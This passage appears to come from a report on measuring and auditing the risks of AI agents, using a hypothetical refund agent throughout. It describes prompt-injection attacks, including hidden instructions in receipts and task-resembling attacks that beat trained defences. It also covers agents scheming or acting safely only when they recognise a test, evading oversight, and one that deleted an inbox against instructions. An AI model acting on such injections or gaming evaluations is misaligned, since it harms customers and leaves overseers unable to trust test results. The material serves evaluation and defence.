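$$R_1 = 0.35(0.78)+0.35(0.85)+0.20(0.95)+0.10(0.90) \approx 0.85$$

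$$R_2 = 0.50(0.70)+0.30(0.80)+0.20(0.90) = 0.77$$

$$\text{Total} = 0.60R_1+0.40R_2 \approx 0.818.$$

The threshold is 80% for each branch and for the total. The data branch passes, the interaction branch fails, and the total just passes at 81.8%. The board receives the status "Green with Exceptions", and the failed branch triggers mandatory repairs.

With the other scores as published, completely failing any one test would bring the total below 80%. T5 scored 0.70 because three of ten attacks succeeded. A fourth successful attack would have reduced the total to 79.8%, and the firm would have lost its green status. Ten attacks are weak evidence for that decision, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

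Better results on other tests can also offset a serious weakness. If the firm finished labelling its files, T1 would rise to 1.0, and the total would still be 80.5% with six of the ten attacks succeeding. Even if every attack succeeded, perfect scores on the six other tests would bring the total to exactly 80%, which passes because the method only requires a score to meet or exceed its threshold.

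Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can dilute local failures, so they check each branch before combining them and record every exception. This keeps the failed branch in the example visible. It works if people read the exceptions along with the colour, which becomes less likely as results from hundreds of agents feed into one company-wide score, as the method intends. Lupo and colleagues used a stricter rule when they rated thirteen existing assurance frameworks on governance, operations and audit, where strength in one area could not make up for weakness in another. That rule would have turned the status in the Copilot example red.

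Another difficulty with the weights is that they combine measures of different things. T1 is a share of files and T5 is a share of attacks, so only the weights that somebody chose determine how much a change in one counts against a change in the other. Lupo and colleagues compare the combined score to a supermarket bill, which reduces many items to one total, but the prices on a bill are all in the same currency.

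Only T5 involves trying to make something bad happen. The other tests, as described, mostly check that a control exists (a label, a policy, a log or a login requirement). None of the four tests in the data branch has a junior employee ask PolicyHelper for the payroll file and then checks the reply. The log in T3 wouldn't prevent a leak, although it would help someone investigate one. The data branch's 85% is therefore not the chance of avoiding a leak, or any other probability of harm. Tests of controls are still worth having, because software can run them every day and detect within hours that someone has switched off a protection. They support the claim that a control is in place, but the claim that sensitive files don't reach the wrong people also needs tests in which the wrong people ask for those files.

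Following the links backwards also shows that the board's claim omits data quality and provenance, which the guardrail covers, and that none of the seven tests measures either. Lupo and colleagues nevertheless say that the result lets management confirm compliance with the guardrail.

### Metrics from an agent's trace

Testers learn one fact about each run of the refund agent from the payment system, and they can use the trace to find out how the agent reached that outcome. Paduraru and colleagues attach rules called "contracts" to the trace. Software can check these rules at a single step or over a whole run. For the refund agent, one contract could require it to look up the order before requesting a refund. Others could restrict it to its permitted tools or require staff approval before a second refund. Testers can derive several metrics from these contracts.

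- Contract violation rate: the fraction of runs that break at least one rule. Testers can also calculate it for each rule.
- First violating step: where in the run the agent first broke a rule. If most failures begin when the agent reads a customer's attachment, engineers know to look there first.
- Unsupported claims: the fraction of the agent's claims that nothing in the trace supports. A second version counts only those that the agent went on to use. If it writes "supervisor approved" on the customer's word alone and then pays, that claim counts in both.
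- Containment rate: the fraction of injected faults that the agent notices and deals with within a set number of steps, without breaking a rule in its final response. If the payment system times out after paying, a careful agent checks whether the money has gone before trying again.
- Allow, rewrite and block rates: how often the software between the agent and its tools lets an action through, changes it or stops it.

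The shop can't replace its payment metric with a violation rate, because violations and harm don't always occur together. The agent might harmlessly break a rule by refunding an entitled customer without looking up the order. It might also follow every rule and still refund a customer who lied convincingly. Violations are useful mainly as an early warning, because an agent that often skips the lookup will probably pay the wrong person eventually.

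The rate of blocked actions is harder to interpret, because it could rise when more customers attack the agent, when an update makes the agent worse, or when an engineer tightens the rules. Paduraru and colleagues suggest reporting the rates separately for high-impact and low-impact actions, and for harmless and malicious requests, which would help tell these explanations apart.

Success@k, a common metric, would be misleading here. It counts a task as solved if any of $k$ runs succeeds, so an agent that is right half the time scores 97% with five attempts. That makes sense for a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts, but the shop pays out on the first attempt. It would do better to check whether any of the five runs paid someone it shouldn't have.

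Testers can also use traces to replay a failed run after each update, if they save its inputs, random seeds and tool results. For this purpose, Paduraru and colleagues define a regression rate, the fraction of tasks that passed before a change and fail after it. They have not yet reported results from a working system for any of these metrics, so it is still unclear how well the violation rate, for instance, would predict real losses.

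### From a list of risks to a number

A company can take its list of harms from a published catalogue instead of writing its own. The catalogues differ in how many of the steps from harm to decision they supply.

The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from existing frameworks, and the 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 of them, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average framework covered only eight of the subdomains, so the repository is a good check for forgotten risks. It names and categorises risks but does not measure them, and Slattery and colleagues note that they could not capture likelihood or severity. After classifying the refund agent's risks, the shop would still have to choose a test for each. The agent's own misjudgement would probably belong under lack of robustness and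 a forged note under security attacks, although both end in the same unauthorised refund. The shop would need random trials for the first and an adversarial search for the second.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) presents a web tool that displays risks next to related incidents and governance documents. Incidents show that a harm has happened, but they don't give its rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well.

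IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus supplies more of the links. It is a set of open-source tools built around a knowledge graph, a database of connected items, according to *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025). The graph connects equivalent risks in different taxonomies, and links risks to recommended actions and to detectors that can run alongside an AI system. The tools can also use a language model to suggest which risks matter for a particular use. The original atlas had no category for agents, but IBM has since added one, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The links from risks to benchmarks are less complete. Bagehorn and colleagues observe that most benchmarks don't come with a mapping from results to risks, and they invite other developers to contribute these connections. So a company can use the tools to get from a named risk to a possible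 safeguard, but often has to find the test itself.

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), also from IBM, describes software that judges whether a risk is relevant to a described use, not how often harm occurs. The software breaks the statement "this risk applies to this use" into smaller claims, searches for evidence on each and accepts the statement if more than half of them have support. The researchers tested it on 200 descriptions based on real AI incidents and 120 pairs, written by ChatGPT, in which the risk was supposed not to apply. It achieved an F1 score of 0.91, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of relevant risks it found. A language model without the search did about as well (0.92) when the statement was positive, but worse (0.87 against 0.91) when the prompt stated that the risk did not apply. Fewer than one in five of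 its citations were fully correct.

The 0.91 measures agreement with labels about relevance, not how often the shop's agent would pay the wrong customer. LITMUS can also treat a lack of evidence as a lack of risk. One test case concerned Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS found research describing accurate prediction models and marked the risk as not applicable. New kinds of failure, including those involving several agents, are especially likely to have little literature, so Tirupathi and colleagues recommend using the tool alongside experts.

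AIR-Bench connects a risk list to a test of model behaviour. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* how it turns AIR 2024, a list of 314 risk types from government regulations and company policies, into a safety benchmark. A company gets a measured result for a model under a heading that its lawyers will recognise. However, Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that AIR-Bench evaluates the model and not the whole system in its context. Its result therefore doesn't reflect the shop's harness.

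Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for the audit company Eticas, and their own taxonomy has the most complete published chain of the five resources. It separates a risk from the mechanisms by which it occurs and attaches tests to each mechanism. A test produces a metric, fixed bands convert the metric into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines a grade from A to E. Their example uses published results from the DecodingTrust benchmark on the leakage of personal data by GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model. Testers put email addresses into the model's input and counted how often it revealed them. It revealed 0% when they just asked, 51% after one example of a model revealing an address, and 84% after three. These results correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E.

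The three rates average 45%, which would have hidden that the model behaved well under a simple request and much worse under light pressure. Grading by the worst result avoids the problem in the Copilot example, where good file labels could compensate for successful attacks. However, a harder test can lower the grade but never raise it, so two auditors who apply different amounts of pressure may grade the same system differently. Their grades are comparable only if they used the same tests.

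The severity bands also depend on how the data leaks. A leak of data from the model's input reaches the highest severity at a rate of 60%, but a leak of memorised training data reaches it at 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the stricter band by arguing that people who typed in the data have some idea that they exposed it, while people whose data the model memorised have none. Their argument is reasonable but rests on judgement, and they describe the bands as a first attempt at calibration. This example is public in full, but Eticas keeps the severity bands for nearly all its other risks private, so outsiders can't check most of the thresholds behind its grades.

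The taxonomy includes a category for agents, but Eticas has so far run the whole chain only for privacy and bias. An unauthorised refund would fit in the taxonomy, but it would have no published test or severity band. The shop would have to choose its own threshold, such as 0.1%, and decide which grade would lead it to take the agent offline.

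## Do existing tests measure the risks they are matched to?

Instead of writing its own tests, the shop could use a benchmark, a published set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose it worries that a customer could take control of the refund agent by hiding instructions in a photographed receipt. Several benchmarks cover this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection. The shop runs one, the agent resists nearly every attack, and the shop records the result next to "prompt injection" in its list of risks.

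The entry is justified only if the test is valid, meaning it measures what the shop uses the result to claim. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, one hidden instruction tells the agent to email a friendly greeting to a stranger. An agent could pass such tests by ignoring anything unrelated to its task, but a thief would ask for something that looks like the agent's normal work, such as a refund for a more expensive item in the same order. So although the test's name matches the risk, it may mostly measure whether the agent notices a change of subject.

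Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *On Task, Off Track*. For each task, they took a correct response and had a language model write attacks meant to produce a similar response that was wrong or harmful. If a user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., a conventional attack might make the assistant print "HACKED", while theirs would change the start time to 11 a.m. They ran both kinds of attack on seven models, in language tasks and in agent tasks from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks.

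Every model did worse against attacks that resembled the user's task, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. In language tasks with three attempts each, standard attacks succeeded against it in 3.2% of cases. Attacks that resembled the task succeeded in 18.4% of cases when they sought harmful responses and 36.7% when they sought incorrect ones. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when testers developed new attacks for it. A low success rate is evidence only about the attacks that testers tried.

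### What forty agent benchmarks cover

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and sorted them into ten categories of risk. A benchmark can have more than one main target, so the category counts add up to more than 40.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
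|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The agent carries out a harmful task for its user | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in documents or tool results redirect the agent | 5 |
| Tool misuse | The agent makes a harmful mistake in a harmless task | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | The agent reaches its target by breaking rules | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude, leak information or pass on errors | 9 |
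| Memory and state | The agent's stored information is corrupted or lost | 7 |
| Environment | The agent harms its physical surroundings or other systems | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent evades oversight or resists shutdown | 6 |
| Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data | 6 |
| Robustness | The agent behaves inconsistently or compounds its own errors | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main target. This gap matters for the shop, because an agent that accepts one customer's story but rejects the same story when it is worded differently is not robust. The first author assigned the categories and used language models to flag doubtful entries. Nobody else coded the benchmarks independently, so small differences between the counts don't mean much.

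A risk can also be matched to many benchmarks and still not be fully tested. Six of the seven memory benchmarks deal only with memory, and in all six an attacker plants the bad information. None of the 40 benchmarks checks whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software condenses a long conversation to save space. Li and colleagues connect this failure to a February 2026 incident in which an agent called OpenClaw started deleting a user's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

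Li and colleagues also compared how the benchmarks work, using six axes:

- Source of pressure: the danger can come from the user, from content the agent reads, from incentives, from other agents or from the agent's own tendencies. Only six benchmarks examine the last of these.
- Realism: 34 benchmarks use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's actions have no outside effects. Four run real software in containers, one uses live websites, and one has a language model imitate the tools.
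- Powers: 26 give the agent a fixed, limited set of tools.
- Scoring: 28 apply fixed rules, such as checking a database afterwards. Most of the others use a language model as judge, alone or combined with rules.
- Unit of failure: 16 look for a single forbidden action. Others judge the final outcome, a pattern across scenarios or an underlying disposition.
- Usefulness: 24 measure safety without checking whether the agent still does its job.

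A refund agent that refused every customer would get a perfect score on a test that measures only safety. An agent can also pass because it tries to follow an attacker's instructions but can't carry them out. A shop using that agent would lose this protection as soon as it upgraded to a more capable model.

Li and colleagues argue that unrealistic environments make agents look safer. They compare results from two benchmarks. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks. The failure rate was 23.9% in ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools. The benchmarks also used different tasks and models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to realism.

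### How far benchmarks disagree about the same models

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of benchmark matters by ranking twelve models on each of four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures misuse, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. Agreement between the four rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Random rankings would usually agree at least that well (p = 0.94).

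Some models' safety rankings reversed between benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm (74% unsafe) and ODCV-Bench (67%) but the safest on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack on them succeeded.

The AgentDojo scores are probably wrong. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents a version of the benchmark that runs on the testing software Li and colleagues used, and it gives an attack success rate of 8.5% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which uses a different set of injection attacks, gives 9.5–12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 but 58–59% for GPT-5.4. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, found notably lower success rates against Claude and GPT models than against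 other families.

A reversed score would explain the anomaly. The documentation defines "security" as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. Li and colleagues subtracted security from 1 to get the attack success rate. If the software was counting successful attacks, the subtraction made the safest models look the most vulnerable. They defend the 100% scores by pointing out that models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if every score were reversed.

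For the eleven models with complete results, reversing the AgentDojo scores raises the agreement between the benchmarks from about 0.19 to about 0.56. The 0.19 is calculated from the published scores with tied models sharing a rank, and the 0.10 may reflect a different treatment of ties. The finding that the benchmarks don't agree at all therefore depends on the doubtful AgentDojo column.

Benchmarks can also disagree because they cover different risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unsafe in 6% of AgentHarm tasks but had the second-worst result on ODCV-Bench, at 45%. A model could reliably refuse to help criminals and still cut corners to meet a sales target, so this gap is a reason to test each risk separately and doesn't discredit either benchmark. Disagreement between two tests of the same risk would cast more doubt on those tests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent could have provided that comparison, but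 ten of the twelve models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so its results could hardly rank them.

### How many benchmarks measure probability and severity?

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, most of them not specific to agents. They coded by hand which risks each one tests for, how it quantifies them and how its measurements connect to the real world. Of the 210, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of malicious prompts, and two explored risks that nobody had anticipated.

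Safety engineers measure a risk by the probability of harm and its severity. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only metric was a proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled justification for the levels. At most 36 benchmarks, then, could have been used to estimate both probability and severity. Yu and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks did not measure either one well enough to guide decisions.

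A failure rate says little about probability unless someone also knows how often the relevant requests arrive. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the two:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of real requests}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. By the formula, the model would give an unwanted answer about self-harm once in 91,000 requests and one with sexual content once in 111, which is more than 800 times as often. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure doesn't follow from its inputs. The formula also leaves out severity, and one answer about self-harm could do far more damage than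 many sexual ones.

Yu and colleagues combine all three quantities in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. For conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimates differed mainly because the researchers assigned 59% of the relevant use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. This comparison could help a regulator decide where to look first, but someone choosing between the models could easily misread it as showing that Claude's responses are safer.

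### BenchRisk: a risk assessment for benchmarks

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a method that lists ways a benchmark could lead its user to a wrong decision. McGregor, Lu and colleagues reviewed 26 benchmarks for language models and identified 57 of these failure modes and 196 mitigations.

Each failure mode has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. Mitigation $i$ reduces the severity by a fraction $a_i$ and the likelihood by a fraction $b_i$. The benchmark earns points for the risk that its mitigations remove:

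$$s-s\prod_i(1-a_i)(1-b_i).$$

One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and tune a model until it passes. Its severity is 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is $0.8\times0.3=0.24$ and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points separately for each of five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, which is how long the benchmark stays useful. They convert each total to a scale on which 100 means that none of the listed risk remains.

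All 26 benchmarks had substantial weaknesses on at least one dimension. The best, AILuminate, averaged 74, and its lowest score was 51, for comprehensiveness. Longevity was the most common weakness, and only two benchmarks scored above 28 on it. AIR-Bench and the privacy part of DecodingTrust, which companies can use to link named risks to measured results, did badly overall, averaging 34 and 28. Eticas converted leakage rates from the privacy part of DecodingTrust into a grade of E.

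These scores depend on expert judgement at every stage. The researchers estimated the severities and the effect of each mitigation, then decided which mitigations each benchmark had adopted. When five of them separately assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.53). One BenchRisk researcher also helped to create AILuminate, which scored highest. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark authors score their own work without providing evidence, on the grounds that they know it best, so outsiders would have to take those scores on trust.

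The method is harder to apply to agents, because most agent benchmarks use simulated environments, and McGregor and colleagues' list excludes problems specific to them, such as whether the simulator is realistic. BenchRisk also gives a test a higher score if its questions are secret. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the questions, but it makes the test harder for others to check. The shop could still borrow the basic exercise and write down how each of its tests might mislead it. Each entry would be a possible defeater for the claim that the test supports.

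### When an agent recognises the test

An agent might behave safely during evaluation because it recognises the test, then pursue other goals once deployed. Li and colleagues include this threat in their autonomy and control category. All six benchmarks in that category run in sandboxes, which may contain clues that the agent is being tested, such as invented company names or an inbox with only five emails. Li and colleagues consider testing for such deception under realistic conditions still limited.

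A test's setup can strongly affect how often an agent schemes, or secretly works against its overseers. In 2026 findings cited by Li and colleagues, Hopman and colleagues reported that removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Closer oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%, although an agent that behaved well only when watched should have schemed less. These results make it risky to assume that a rate measured in one setup applies to a slightly different one, though they don't establish that the agents recognised a test.

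A simple calculation shows what recognition would do to the shop's clean trials. Suppose the agent recognises a fraction $r$ of the trials and never pays an unauthorised refund in those. Only the other trials provide information about its behaviour in use, so the 95% upper bound after $n$ clean trials rises from $3/n$ to

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)n}.$$

If the agent recognised 90% of the trials, 3,000 clean ones would support a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognised all of them, they would support no bound. The shop can't measure $r$ directly, but it can audit a random sample of real refunds and compare their error rate with the rate in its tests. It can also rely more on the harness, since ordinary software that rejects refunds above the limit can't recognise a test and behave differently in it.

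### When every model gets the same score

A test is saturated when nearly every system gets the best possible score, and InjecAgent is close to that point. Li and colleagues chose its harder setting because the basic one produced almost no successful attacks, but still no attack succeeded against ten of the twelve models. With only 50 cases per model, a score of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%. Two models could both score 0% even if one fell for one attack in a thousand and the other for one in twenty.

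Capability tests saturate too, which matters for arguments that a model is unable to do something dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

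*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the test was nearly saturated again by March. The estimate for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because that interval includes a full working week, a developer could not have used this test to show that the model couldn't do a week's work unaided.

METR responded with harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Open-ended tasks like this can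 still expose differences between models and people, but human experts have to judge the results, which makes the tests slower and harder to repeat.

### What an imperfect test can still rule out

Failures are often informative even in a poor test, because a single failure can refute a claim that something never happens. But the failure must also be possible in use. A failure by the shop's agent would not count against it if the testers had given it a tool it doesn't normally have, or if it had paid only because it treated the scenario as a game.

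Yu and colleagues go further and suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, with a safety margin added for what the test missed. That works only if the test requests are no harder than the real ones. An agent will fail more often on a benchmark made up entirely of attacks than in a shop where attacks are rare, which is why their formula multiplies the failure rate by the share of real requests that are attacks.

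A pass can also rule out a weakness if an agent with that weakness would probably have failed. InjecAgent meets this condition for crude weaknesses. Attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 42% of the time, so a model that resists all 50 is very unlikely to be as vulnerable to them. The shop could use the benchmark to reject unsuitable models with little effort, but not to rank those that pass.

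The shop can check its own tests for the same condition by deliberately weakening the agent. It could remove the instruction to verify a supervisor's approval and run the usual trials. If the weakened agent also passes, the original agent's pass is no evidence that it checks approvals.

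## What must an agent's audit trail record, and how is tampering detected?

To check whether the refund agent behaves in the shop as it did in its tests, an auditor has to examine a sample of real refunds. Suppose the auditor picks an $80 refund for a coat that the customer returned after the deadline. The payment records show the refund but not the reason for it. The auditor needs to know what the agent saw, what it did, on whose authority it acted and what followed. The agent can't reliably supply this information weeks later, and by then the shop may have changed the agent's model, so the harness has to record it as the agent works.

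### What to record at each step

An entry for one step should contain the following:

- Assembled input: everything the harness put in front of the model, including instructions, the conversation, retrieved documents and recalled memories, with the source of each. The chat alone wouldn't reveal that the agent had also read an old note about a supervisor's exception.
- Tool call and arguments: the request the agent wrote and the request the harness actually ran, because the harness may change or block it.
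- Result: what the payment system returned, as opposed to the agent's account of it.
- Approval: who approved the action, exactly what they approved and when.
- Identity: the customer, the agent and anyone else on whose behalf the agent acted.
- Versions: the model, instructions, tools, harness and policy in force.
- Time: a timestamp from the harness and a sequence number.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that stores most of these fields as one structured entry per action. The arguments matter because an auditor can't tell from an entry that reads "refund: allowed" who received the money or how much was refunded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found this gap in a draft internet standard for authorising agents, whose seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

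Approvals are also easy to record badly. Zhao invents a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that somebody clicked in its chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has none for that recipient and file. The log entry shows only that the chat interface recorded a confirmation under someone's account. Likewise, if the refund agent's log contains a supervisor's approval for the coat refund, the auditor should look for a matching approval in the staff system.

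An agent that retries a task after a crash may use a single approval twice. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore record how many times an agent has used each approval. They cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through monitoring software. Because the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, the software flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

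The harness should write the entries, since a model can misreport what it read or did. The harness also shouldn't trust text that only looks like a record. In the replay study, one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it closed this gap.

An agent's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acted. Wang and colleagues classify it as a self-report because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

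The trail also has to cover changes that people make between runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model, prompts and settings were live that day, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, in the same trail as technical events.

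### How much detail is enough?

Wang and colleagues distinguish several levels of detail:

- Run: the task and its outcome, which is enough for a rough audit.
- Step: each retrieval, tool call and memory operation, which helps engineers find where a run went wrong.
- Tool call and parameter: each argument and where its value came from. Safety software needs this to stop a payment to an account number that the agent read in a stranger's email.
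- Claim: the evidence behind each statement, such as "a supervisor agreed".
- Token: individual words or parts of words, the finest and most expensive level.

More detailed records take up more storage, expose more private data and need more work to label. An auditor also can't answer some questions from records alone, however detailed they are. Even a log of every token wouldn't establish that the customer's story caused the coat refund. To find out, engineers would have to rerun the conversation without the story, probably several times, and see whether the agent still gives the refund. Somebody would still have to judge whether the story justified the refund.

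Wang and colleagues therefore suggest logging at the step level and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people to assess the evidence. They also say that high-impact tool use may need parameter-level records, so the refund agent's step-level entries should still include every argument.

### Events that ordinary logs miss

A log of prompts and tool calls can look complete but omit what happened to information between them. Shah and Kathrotia propose a log entry for each of eight points at which a harness moves information: when it brings in observations, assembles the model's input, compacts long conversations, writes memories, merges memories, carries out actions, rolls back failed work, and delegates tasks to other agents.

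Compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. In one benchmark, compaction software kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If a manager told the refund agent not to accept late returns this week, the summary might omit that instruction, and an ordinary log would show only that the agent later accepted a late return. An audit entry should list the constraints before and after compaction and point to the full transcript.

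Merging memories can remove the reasons to doubt them. For example, "The customer says a supervisor agreed" might become "a supervisor agreed". In another study Shah and Kathrotia cite, merged memories lost restrictions that came with the original source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The entry for a merged memory should identify the original memories and record how much authority their sources had.

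Rollback is the hardest of the eight to observe from outside. When an agent abandons a line of work, the harness removes it from the conversation, but the server running the model may keep calculations it made from the removed text. In a third study, these saved calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Even a complete log of the model's input would not have shown the cause, because the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which server state goes with each restored version. Some commercial providers hide that state, and the harness can then only record it as unknown.

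Shah and Kathrotia tested their entries on 240 simulated tasks, planting faults in half of them. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults. Records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, revealed 28 but raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs. The full set of entries revealed 118, with no false alarms. The test design favoured the new entries, because the faults were planted at the points those entries cover. The results establish that ordinary logs lack the information needed to find such faults, but not how many real failures are of this kind.

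### When a log exists but doesn't answer the question

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could have an extensive log and still be unable to show who authorised the coat refund.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple rules mistake the existence of records for sufficient evidence. The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases in eight record formats, and its eight kinds of question include who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and with which versions. The evidence is complete in eight cases. Solozobov altered the other 56 by removing something, such as the approval or the policy, or by making the identities conflict.

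The main measure is the overclaim rate, the share of all cases in which a rule accepts the evidence as sufficient although something necessary is missing. A rule that accepted any case with a trace overclaimed in 48 of the 64 cases (75%), as did a rule that accepted any record in a valid format. A rule that required a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record, overclaimed in 50%. It accepted every case in which the approval or the policy was missing, because a secure record of an action needn't include the authority for it.

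Solozobov deliberately chose weak rules and made seven out of every eight cases incomplete, so the 75% doesn't estimate how many real logs are inadequate. A rule that accepted everything would have overclaimed in 87.5% of cases. Two stricter rules accepted only the eight complete cases. One required four kinds of document, and the other applied validity checks specific to each format. Solozobov's own scorer, which assesses each question separately, also avoided overclaiming, but it classified only 56% of the individual answers correctly. It scored 75% on the question of who acted, but always answering "sufficient" would have given the same score.

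The benchmark therefore doesn't show that anyone needs a special scorer, but it suggests a simple check. The shop could choose a few refunds at random and try to answer each of the auditor's questions using only the log.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Once the log has the right contents, the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has changed them. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, or hash. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that matches it. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of entry $i$ is

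$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ \text{record}_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's fingerprint and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The number $i$ makes gaps and changes of order easier to spot.

Suppose the log of the coat refund has three entries, and an employee later changes the second to hide the missing approval. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

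| Entry | Original record | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up the order; return deadline has passed | 5e1a | 5e1a |
| 2 | Harness allows an $80 refund; staff approval: **no** (edited to **yes**) | c07b | 1f66 |
| 3 | Payment system reports $80 paid | 92d4 | 7ab3 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 1f66 for the second entry instead of c07b, which reveals the edit. If the employee also replaces the stored c07b with 1f66, the second entry looks correct, but the third no longer matches because its stored fingerprint depended on c07b. To hide the change, the employee would also have to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

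Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the final entry, which has no later entry to protect it. To close this gap, they grouped events into batches of 100 and used a Merkle tree to calculate one fingerprint for each batch. The tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. It also lets someone prove that an entry belongs to a batch by supplying about seven fingerprints instead of all 100 entries.

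### Missing entries and rewritten chains

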